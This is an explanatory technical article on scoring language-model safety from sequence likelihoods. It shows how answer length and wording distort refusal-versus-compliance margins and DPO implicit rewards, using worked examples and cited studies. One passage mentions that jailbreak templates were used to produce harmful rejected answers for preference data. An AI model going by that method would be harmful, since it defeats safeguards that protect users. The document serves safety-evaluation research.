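# Answer length and safety scores based on sequence likelihoods

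## How is a model's safety read from the probabilities it assigns?

Researchers compute a likelihood-based safety score from the probabilities a language model assigns to existing texts, without having the model generate any. Usually, a researcher pairs a harmful request with one safe answer (most often a refusal) and one unsafe answer, then checks to which answer the model assigns a higher probability. Researchers use these scores in safety evaluations, in studies of how training changes a model, and as part of training methods. The scores' main weakness is that safe and unsafe answers tend to differ in length and style as well as safety, and all of these affect a text's probability.

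### From tokens to a margin

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

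The same next-token probabilities also give the probability of a complete answer, by the chain rule. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This sum is the log-likelihood of the answer, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). No term can be above zero, since no probability exceeds 1. Researchers compute the sum by teacher forcing. They feed the model the prompt and the fixed answer, and at each position they read off the probability of the answer's next token, whether or not the model would have chosen it. One forward pass (one run through the network) is enough to score the whole answer.

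Take the prompt "How do I get into a locked house without a key?" The safe answer is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The compliant one is "Sure. First check whether someone has left a back door or a window open. If not, call the landlord or a locksmith, who can usually let you in within the hour." Suppose the model gives the refusal a log-likelihood of −6 nats and the advice −36. The log-likelihood margin is the first minus the second:

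$$M = \log P(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x) = -6 - (-36) = 30.$$

A positive margin means the model gives the safe answer a higher probability. A margin of 30 nats makes this refusal about ten trillion times as probable as this piece of advice. Some of that margin reflects length rather than caution, because the advice has roughly three times as many tokens and nearly every token lowers the total log-probability a little further.

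In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) used the margin to study models that apply one block of weights several times. An operator can save money by running fewer repetitions, and they tested whether this makes the model less safe. For each harmful prompt, they computed the probability of a fixed refusal sentence and of a sentence that begins to comply ("Sure, here is how to ..."), and took the difference. They did the same on harmless prompts to separate a general change in the tendency to refuse from one specific to harmful content.

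Other researchers replace the single refusal with a list. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a set of stock refusals, including "I'm sorry" and its Swahili counterpart "Samahani". The paper warns that this total favours shorter phrases, and offers a second score divided by the number of tokens, the most common kind of length normalization. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) builds its margin from two word lists, with 26 entries for refusal and 21 for compliance. The refusal list contains "I can't" and "Sorry", but also "policy", "illegal" and "dangerous", which could appear in a helpful answer that includes a warning. The paper treats the lists as a deliberate simplification, calibrates the margins against matched reference prompts, and reports that its conclusions hold when the lists are changed.

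### Why researchers score instead of sampling

The alternative is to sample the model's answers and summarise them with measures such as the refusal rate and the harmful-answer rate. Reading thousands of answers by hand is tedious, so a second model, the judge, usually labels each one.

Judging generated answers introduces errors. Azizi and colleagues also generated answers to 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Their judge could count rambling, broken text as harmful help, so they had to filter out such text first. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, compared several ways of labelling the same set of answers from one model to harmless questions that sound dangerous. On one benchmark, human readers labelled 74% of the answers as compliant. A judge model labelled 81% as compliant under one set of instructions and 71% under a stricter set, and a widely used classifier labelled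 79%. Computing a log-likelihood requires neither a judge nor a limit on how long the model may write.

Likelihood scores also save computation. Anyone who releases or modifies open models may have dozens of related versions to check, and generating and judging a fresh set of answers for each one takes a lot of work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, give this as the reason for their own shortcut, which reads a model's internal representations instead of its output probabilities and needs only forward passes over the prompts. With the calibration data already in hand, it evaluated five models between 3.2 and 80.5 times faster than the generate-and-judge procedure they compared it with. Likelihood scores use different information but also avoid generating and judging new answers.

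Another reason to use a log-likelihood is that a model can be trained to raise it. It is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly as the model's weights change, so an optimizer can work out which way to move each weight. A refusal rate has no such gradient because it is a count of labels. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) describes standard safety tuning as minimizing the negative log-likelihood of a safe answer to a harmful query, which is the chain-rule sum above with its sign reversed. Researchers therefore often score a model on nearly the same quantity that training has been raising.

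The most important safety reason to use a model's probabilities is probably that they can reveal rare behaviour, such as a harmful answer given once in ten thousand tries, without anyone having to sample it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful questions, with no trick wording, to five safety-tuned models. When each model gave one greedy answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 samples per question, Llama produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions, and Qwen to 63.9%. The smaller test had missed nearly all of this behaviour, as well as the difference between the two models. Finding it by sampling required judging more than three million answers per model.

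*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) considers several ways to estimate the probability that a query draws out dangerous chemical or biological information. The probability of one specific harmful sentence takes a single forward pass to compute, but it may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions, which it could word in countless other ways. The probability of a key word within that sentence takes equally little compute and is higher, but it assumes that an attacker can write the first part of the model's answer. Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring the chance of a dangerous answer, but takes the most compute. Jones, Tong and colleagues used the first two measures for most of their experiments.

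### Preference pairs and implicit rewards

Much of the data behind these scores comes as preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or a model has marked as better. The better answer is called the preferred or chosen answer, $y^+$, and the other is called the rejected answer, $y^-$. In safety data, the chosen answer is usually the safer one, though not necessarily a refusal.

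A reward model is a network trained on such pairs to give any answer a single number, $r(x, y)$. The standard recipe, which Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also follow, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that the first answer is the preferred one:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability for the pairs in the dataset. The probability depends only on the difference, so the model learns which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good.

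Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs directly, next to a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from which training started. The reward becomes implicit in the two models' probabilities:

$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

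In this formula $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is a positive coefficient that the developer sets. An answer earns a high implicit reward when training has made it more probable than it used to be, however improbable it remains. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and DPO minimizes

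$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-)\big).$$

The reward margin and the log-likelihood margin can disagree about the same pair. In the locked-house example, with the refusal as the preferred answer, suppose the reference model had given the refusal −6 nats and the advice −40, and training left the refusal where it was but raised the advice to −36. With $\beta = 0.1$, the refusal has an implicit reward of 0 and the advice one of 0.4, so the reward margin is −0.4, while the log-likelihood margin is still positive, at +30. This pair would count as wrong under reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, but as right under ranking accuracy, the share in which the preferred answer has the higher probability.

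### Are safe answers really shorter?

The locked-house example pairs a short refusal with a longer set of instructions. Safety data only partly fits this pattern, though people tend to picture it that way.

Some refusals are very short. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Llama model on different kinds of safe answer and measured their refusals. These averaged about 17 words for the copy trained on fixed refusal strings and about 71 for the copy trained on answers that explain what is wrong with the request. Refusals ranged overall from 6 to 95 words, though the upper end is probably too low because the researchers stopped every answer at 100 tokens. The explanatory answers in the training data averaged 117 words. An explanatory refusal can easily be longer than a brief harmful answer, and it is certainly longer than the one-sentence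 "Sure, here is how to ..." that some margins use as the unsafe answer.

Explanatory refusals are common. Kim and Kim examined the safety examples in a public dataset, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, and found that 1,922 of 2,163 answers open with a refusal and then explain it. In a sample they rewrote into a uniform format, the refusal statement averaged 89 characters alone and 457 with its explanation. So a researcher who keeps only the first sentence of each safe answer cuts it to about a fifth of its length.

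In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of some 169,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, the length gap between chosen and rejected answers nearly vanishes. Oprea and Bâra report a mean of 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones. Those totals appear to include the earlier conversation that both answers share, so the difference between them is more reliable than either total. On average, the chosen answer is longer by fewer than three words. Individual pairs can differ much more. In one example they reprint, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The chosen reply suggests deep breaths and mindfulness in 50 words, while the 20-word rejected reply expresses pleasure that the user is enjoying the alcohol. The average also combines helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, so it doesn't show how length differs in the harmful cases alone.

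The way a developer builds the pairs can even reverse the gap. NVIDIA assembled safety pairs to train a reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano, a recent model with about 30 billion parameters. For a harmful prompt, the chosen answer comes from a model that received the prompt inside a protective wrapper, with a refusal strategy suited to the topic. Prompts about self-harm, for instance, call for an answer that points to a helpline. The rejected answer is harmful. NVIDIA obtained it either with jailbreak templates (wording designed to defeat a model's safeguards) or by asking directly and using a classifier to pick out the harmful results. For a harmless prompt, the chosen answer is an ordinary helpful reply, and the rejected one is a needless refusal produced deliberately with a template. Five open models write the candidates, and NVIDIA picks one pair per prompt at random.

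For the harmless prompts in such data, the refusal is the answer to avoid, and it is quite likely the shorter of the two. For the harmful prompts, a referral to a helpline might be longer or shorter than the jailbroken answer. Whether safe answers are longer or shorter, and by how much, therefore depends on the dataset.

### Refusals share an opening

Many refusals start the same way. Zhang and colleagues gave two safety-trained models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and tallied the first five words of each answer. The most common opening accounted for around 1% of the answers to harmless instructions and more than 20% of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information". Refusal wording also almost always appears at the start of an answer, if it appears at all. Yuan and colleagues looked for it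 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 800 attack prompts, and found it within the first five tokens in 478 answers and later in only 2.

When a model habitually refuses with a stock phrase, the next few tokens after "I cannot" each have a probability close to 1, so they lower the answer's total log-probability very little. A margin that uses such a phrase as its safe answer therefore partly measures how predictable the phrase is to the model.

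With a different model, the same phrase can lower the safe answer's score. Zhang and colleagues computed one Llama-3-8B model's loss, the average negative log-probability per token, on several kinds of answer to the same four harmful prompts. A fixed refusal had a loss of 6.74, only slightly lower than the 7.09 for an arbitrary fixed string. A fixed refusal with an explanation had a loss of 4.30, and safe answers written for each prompt had a loss of 1.23. Four prompts is a tiny sample, but the losses for the three kinds of safe answer span more than five nats per token, so a researcher who swaps one kind for another will get a different margin from an unchanged model.

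## What does a summed margin measure when the two answers differ in length?

Zhang and colleagues reported the average loss per token. Multiplying that average by the number of tokens and reversing the sign gives the log-likelihood of the whole answer, so a summed margin also depends on how long each answer is. When a researcher pairs a 12-token refusal with 200 tokens of instructions, the difference in length can easily outweigh everything else in the margin.

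### How the sum falls with length

A token with a probability of 0.99 lowers an answer's summed log-likelihood by 0.01 nats, one with a probability of 0.5 by 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 by 4.6 nats. A long answer therefore has a low log-likelihood even when every word in it is a sensible choice. The sum falls faster when the text is less predictable to the model.

For text that a model samples itself, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved what the rate is. As the text grows, its average cost per token (the negative log-probability) converges to the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew the tokens. Entropy is the expected cost of the next token. It is near zero when one continuation is almost certain and high when many are plausible. The proof does not require the tokens to be independent of one another,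 so it applies to real language models. For a long sampled answer of $n$ tokens with average entropy $h$,

$$\log P(y \mid x) \approx -n h.$$

Safety evaluations often score answers that a person or another model wrote, and these can have higher surprisal (negative log-likelihood) per token than text the model generates itself. When Mudireddy and colleagues ran a magazine article and a ChatGPT text through Llama 3.1 8B, the average surprisal of both was clearly higher than the entropy of the model's predictions. Memorized text has very low surprisal. On an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, the average entropy was only 0.11 bits (0.08 nats) per token, and the average surprisal was lower still. Even at 0.08 nats per token, 300 tokens would total about 23 nats, roughly as much as 20 tokens of much less predictable prose. Length alone does not determine the sum, but almost any answer of hundreds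 of tokens will have a far lower log-likelihood than a stock refusal.

### One string or a whole kind of answer

A summed margin compares two exact strings. Someone evaluating safety usually wants to know how likely the model is to refuse in any words at all. Let $R$ be the set of all refusals to a prompt and $C$ the set of all compliant answers. The probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its members, and the log-odds of refusal are

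$$L = \log \frac{\sum_{y \in R} P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y \in C} P(y \mid x)}.$$

$L$ is 0 if the model is equally likely to refuse and to comply, 2.2 if it is nine times as likely to refuse, and −2.2 if it is nine times as likely to comply. We can't list every possible refusal or compliant answer, but we can estimate $L$ by sampling. If 100 samples contain 90 refusals and 10 compliant answers, $L$ is about 2.2.

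The margin $M$ and the log-odds $L$ are linked by a simple identity. The probability of a particular refusal equals the probability of refusing at all, times the probability of that wording given that the model refuses. The same holds for compliant answers, so

$$M = L + \big[\log P(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x, R) - \log P(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x, C)\big].$$

The term in brackets depends on how much of each set's probability falls on the one wording the researcher picked, not on how often the model refuses. A long unsafe answer is one of a huge number of possible wordings, so the term can be tens or hundreds of nats.

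### Two invented models

Suppose Model A complies with a harmful request 90% of the time. When it refuses, it always uses the same 12-token sentence. The only uncertainty is whether it will refuse at all, so the sentence has a log-likelihood of $\ln 0.1 = -2.3$. Its compliant answers have 200 tokens and vary in wording. Apart from the choice to comply, each token costs 0.5 nats, so a typical compliant answer has a log-likelihood of $\ln 0.9 - 100 = -100.1$. The summed margin is

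$$M_A = -2.3 - (-100.1) = 97.8,$$

which strongly favours refusal. The true log-odds of refusal are $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$. The margin has the wrong sign.

Model B refuses 90% of the time, in varied wording. Its refusals have 20 tokens at 1.2 nats each, which gives $\ln 0.9 - 24 = -24.1$. When it complies, it writes 400 tokens at 0.4 nats each, which gives $\ln 0.1 - 160 = -162.3$. The margin is

$$M_B = -24.1 - (-162.3) = 138.2,$$

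and the true log-odds are +2.2. Here the sign is right, but only because B's refusals are so much shorter than its compliant answers. The table adds one variation on each model. In the first, training has raised A's refusal rate to 90% and changed nothing else. In the second, B explains its refusals at length, in 200 tokens at the same 1.2 nats each.

| Model | Refusal rate | True log-odds of refusal | Summed margin |
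|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −2.2 | +97.8 |
| A, after training to refuse | 90% | +2.2 | +102.2 |
| B | 90% | +2.2 | +138.2 |
| B, with long refusals | 90% | +2.2 | −77.8 |

Training turned A from a model that nearly always complies into one that nearly always refuses, but it raised the margin by only 4.4 nats. A researcher could get about the same rise from the untrained model by picking a compliant answer nine tokens longer. A's margin would turn negative only if its refusals became rarer than about one in $10^{43}$. B with long refusals is as safe as the original B, but its margin favours compliance.

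Converting the margin into a percentage does not correct for the difference in length. Some researchers make the conversion by exponentiating the two scores and dividing each result by their total. With summed scores, this would give Model A a "refusal probability" of nearly 100%, when its real probability of refusing is 10%. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) computes this kind of two-answer score from per-token averages and describes it as a relative preference between two fixed candidates, not a calibrated probability over all possible answers.

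Model A's numbers are invented, but real models behave this way. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) showed in *MAP's not dead yet* that the mode of a model's output, meaning the single most probable string, can be a bad answer even if the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. In their example, a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good possible abstracts, and a small share of the training data consists of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract has so little probability that a bad output becomes the mode even if only one training example in a trillion is bad, although sampling from the model would almost never produce it.

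An exact search, which is guaranteed to find the mode (the most probable answer), found that the mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions given to LLaMA-7B, a raw text predictor. The share was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. In a translation model, the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentences got longer, yet the empty translation was the mode more often, because the probability of each individual good translation fell faster. Similarly, a model could refuse less often on requests that call for longer answers and still get a higher margin on them.

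*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) applies the argument to refusals. Refusals vary so little in wording that one of them might be the mode even when the model has only a 1% chance of refusing. If there were only one refusal sentence and compliant answers had 0.5 nats per token, as in Model A, compliant answers of ten tokens would be long enough for the refusal to be the mode.

### Competition between wordings

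Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the underlying problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Different ways of saying the same thing compete for a fixed amount of probability, so an answer with many paraphrases leaves little for each of them. In one of their examples, a test question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a correct answer that isn't listed, and so give "Whirlpool bath", the only sensible option, a low score. In another example, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher when the first option is written as "U.S. of A."

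Competition and length are closely related. A token lowers an answer's likelihood only because the model also gave probability to other tokens at that point. If those other tokens would also have led to compliant answers, they take probability from this particular answer but not from compliance as a whole. Longer answers have more points where this can happen. But not all of the lost probability goes to good alternatives. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that models may also assign too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, which would penalize long answers even if they had no paraphrases.

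To remove the competition, the researchers reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect. The original format scores possible endings to a sentence such as "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first more than fifty times as likely as the second, although they mean nearly the same. The reversed format scores the same ending, "the bar closed", after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was 3:30AM so". The ending's log-probability was about −12 in both cases.

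Reversing the questions also made the scored text the same for both options, so summed, averaged and prior-corrected scores gave identical accuracies. It did not reliably improve accuracy. Under summed scoring, accuracy rose for four of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may partly explain these mixed results. The experiment is good evidence that wording affects the scores, but weaker evidence that wording was the main cause of wrong answers.

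Safety researchers partly avoid the competition when they score only the opening of a refusal, because the probability of an opening is the total probability of every answer that starts with those words. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures how inclined Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to refuse by the probability of the opening "I can't", summed over two forms of the apostrophe. In a labelled set of answers to 11,000 prompts, this opening accounted for about 88% of refusals. The score still separated refused prompts from answered ones only moderately well. In a pair with one of each, the refused prompt had the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

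*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* adds up the probabilities of several stock refusals, which covers more wordings than a single refusal would. Such a list can also match helpful replies. The one in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) includes "No,", which could begin a helpful answer to a yes-or-no question. But the total has a practical advantage over a margin between two full answers. If nearly every answer either refuses or complies, one minus the total for refusals approximates the probability of complying, so nobody has to list the many possible compliant answers.

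### Short options in multiple-choice tests

Much of what researchers know about this bias comes from multiple-choice tests, where evaluators have long treated the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. The options usually differ in length by only a few words, so length should matter much less than it does when comparing a refusal with a page of instructions.

Holtzman and colleagues scored the same options by sum and by average per token, and their results for the largest GPT-3 model give a rough idea of the size of the length effect. Averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, and from 33.2% to 43.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0% on ARC-Easy and from 61.0% to 57.4% on CommonsenseQA. Averaging should not have lowered accuracy if the only fault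 of summed scores were a penalty on long correct answers. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) points out that the average has its own bias, towards predictable options.

*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the scoring method changes a study's conclusions. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, questions about seven kinds of language use, including irony, metaphor and deceit, with 20 to 40 items for each. They compared five ways of getting an answer, from free generation to scoring each option's text, and scored the texts by summed, averaged and prior-corrected probabilities. Choosing a letter or number that stood for an option worked best for three of the models, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did slightly better with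 free generation. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. The study shows that scoring rules can change a result, but it does not isolate the effect of length.

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared ways of testing base models (models without assistant training) on 80 tasks in four languages. They note that raw log-likelihood can favour short options. They asked which scoring choices give a useful signal during training, meaning scores that rise steadily, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. Across 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, dividing by the number of characters gave a more useful signal in 55% of its comparisons with other normalization options, where 50% would mean no advantage. This small advantage does not show that dividing by characters reduces the bias towards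 short options.

Qian and colleagues also found that two setups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6. One setup scored the full text of each option without correcting for length. The other had the model pick a letter, so all options were equally long. The setups differed in three other ways, including how the researchers averaged over tasks, so length may have contributed little to the reversal. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Tsvilodub and colleagues counted how often a model picks a wrong option because it is shorter. Longer texts tend to score lower because of the arithmetic, but how much this matters in practice depends on the test.

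### Where a summed margin still carries information

Linguists face a similar problem when they use probabilities to test how well a model has learned grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that the probability of a sentence reflects both how likely its message is and whether it is grammatical. A model might assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself" because sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about Cordelia. Linguists therefore use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail but have almost the same message, length and vocabulary. In tests on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, differences in log-probability within pairs tracked human judgements, but probability separated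 grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not matched.

A refusal and a set of instructions are about as far from a minimal pair as two answers can be. A researcher can instead keep the pair fixed and change the model. Writing $W$ for the bracketed wording term in the earlier formula, the difference between the margins of two models is

$$M_2 - M_1 = (L_2 - L_1) + (W_2 - W_1).$$

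If the wording term is the same for both models, subtracting one model's margin from the other's cancels it, however large it is. The term cancelled in this way when Model A learned to refuse. Its margin of 97.8 was meaningless alone, but the rise of 4.4 nats equalled the change in the true log-odds. Comparison with a reference model relies on the same subtraction.

The cancellation is usually only partial, because training also changes how predictable a text is. Suppose training raises A's refusal rate from 10% to 90% and also lowers the average negative log-likelihood of its compliant text from 0.5 to 0.45 nats per token. The log-odds of refusal rise by 4.4, but the log-likelihood of the 200-token compliant answer rises by 10 nats. The margin therefore falls from 97.8 to 92.2, which makes the model look less safe even though it refuses more often.

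Changes of this size are realistic. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy, or roughly the effective number of plausible next tokens. Alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, typically cut it by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2, which lowers the expected negative log-probability of a token by 2.3 nats. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the DPO stage alone lowered the branching factor by 20.5% on a story-writing task. That is about 0.2 nats per token, or more than 40 nats over 200 tokens, while a change in refusal rate from 10% to 90% changes the log-odds of refusal by 4.4 nats.

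These figures describe text that the models sampled themselves. A fixed answer may not become more likely at the same rate, and it may become less likely if training discouraged its style. The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer goes on, so the change per token may differ between a short refusal and a long answer. Even a small change per token can add up to more in the longer answer because it has more tokens.

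Researchers lose even the partial cancellation if they only compare how many pairs have a positive margin. Model A favoured the refusal both before and after it learned to refuse, so the count would have shown no change. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) show how much the scoring rule can matter in such comparisons. They tested models before and after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. On HaluEval, 2,000 items that each pair a correct answer with a made-up one, they used both scoring rules on the same answers and the same 16-bit and 4-bit versions of SmolLM2-1.7B. After quantization, accuracy rose by 9.8 percentage points with scores averaged per token, but by only 0.8 points with summed scores, which was not statistically significant.

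This was not typical, as the two rules gave significantly different changes in only six of 64 comparisons (eight models, two levels of quantization and four sets of items), all six on HaluEval. Quantization may have changed how much each token lowers an answer's summed score on HaluEval, or differences in length may have kept many summed margins too far from zero to change sign. The accuracies alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

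The other option is to keep both the model and the pair fixed and change the prompt, as Azizi and colleagues did with harmful and harmless requests. This works best with generic answers such as "Sure, here is how to ...", which could follow almost any request. Detailed instructions for one task would be improbable after a request for anything else, whether or not the model would help. Even with generic answers, the prompt can affect the average log-probability per token. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor was higher when models received unexpected or garbled feedback mid-task than when the feedback matched expectations. An attack prompt padded with strange text could have a similar effect, and its margin would then differ from a plain request's even if the model were equally likely to refuse both.

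## Does comparing with a reference model remove the effect of length?

Comparing with a reference model removes part of the effect of length. A long answer also has a low log-likelihood under the reference model, and the implicit reward subtracts this. If training has changed nothing, every answer has an implicit reward of zero, whatever its length. After training, the subtraction leaves the sum of the changes in each token's log-probability, and a long answer has more changes to sum. In theory, this need not cause a length bias, because the derivation of DPO yields a reward that doesn't depend on length if the underlying preferences don't, but trained models don't reliably reach that ideal.

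### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO starts from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. For a given prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from $\pi$. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

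To find the best model, define a new distribution that multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

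$$r(x, y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and drops $\beta \log Z(x)$, which leaves the implicit reward. This is harmless within a pair, because the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. It is not harmless across prompts. Suppose every refusal is worth 1 and every compliant answer 0, with $\beta = 0.1$, and training reaches the optimum on two prompts that the reference model treats differently:

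| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's refusal rate | 90% | 10% |
| $\beta \log Z(x)$ | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Implicit reward of a refusal | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Implicit reward of a compliant answer | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Reward margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The margins match, as they should. But a refusal of prompt B has about 20 times the implicit reward of an equally good refusal of prompt A, only because the reference model rarely refused prompt B. A researcher therefore can't pick a threshold of implicit reward above which an answer counts as safe. A low average implicit reward for refusals also doesn't mean that the model is unlikely to refuse, since the reference model may already have refused nearly everything.

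The table also doesn't depend on how long the answers are. Every refusal has the same reward, so the optimum multiplies the probability of every refusal to a given prompt by the same factor. The model refuses more often, but the relative probabilities of differently worded refusals stay the same, as do those of compliant answers. The wording term, which made the summed margin misleading, is therefore identical in the two models and cancels exactly.

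Comparing with a reference model removes the effect of length only if preferences don't depend on length or style and training reaches the optimum. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give reasons to doubt both. Many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, so a model may learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies quality, such as length. Training on a fixed set of pairs also may not reach the optimum that the derivation assumes.

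Any model is the optimum for its own implicit reward, as long as the reference model gives some probability to everything the model might write. This known result can make the implicit reward look better founded than it is, because it holds even for a model that was never trained on preference pairs. A chatbot fine-tuned on legal contracts, for example, would have an implicit reward that favours the prose of contracts. The result therefore can't show that the reward reflects what people prefer.

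### A sum of small changes

By the chain rule, the implicit reward is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Each term is positive if training made that token more probable and negative if it made the token less probable. A log-likelihood can only fall as an answer gets longer, but an implicit reward can move in either direction.

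For answers that the trained model samples itself, the direction is predictable on average. The expected implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

and this divergence is itself a sum, with one term for each position in the answer. Each term is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position, averaged over what the trained model has written so far. None of the terms can be negative, so the expected running total never shrinks as an answer goes on. If the two models differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token and $\beta$ is 0.1, the expected total is 0.1 after 20 tokens and 2.0 after 400. The later tokens don't have to be any better or safer for this to happen.

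Finished answers of different lengths need one more term. Among the trained model's samples that are exactly $n$ tokens long, the average implicit reward is

$$\beta\left[\log \frac{P_\theta(n)}{P_{\text{ref}}(n)} + \mathrm{KL}_n\right],$$

where $P(n)$ is the probability that a model's answer has $n$ tokens, and $\mathrm{KL}_n$ measures how much the two models' wording differs among answers of that length. Long answers can score well because training made the model more verbose, which raises the first term, or because small differences in wording have had more room to add up. If training made long answers rarer, the first term may offset the second.

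Reward benchmarks and preference datasets usually contain texts that the trained model did not write. For texts from some other source $q$, the expected implicit reward is

$$\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big].$$

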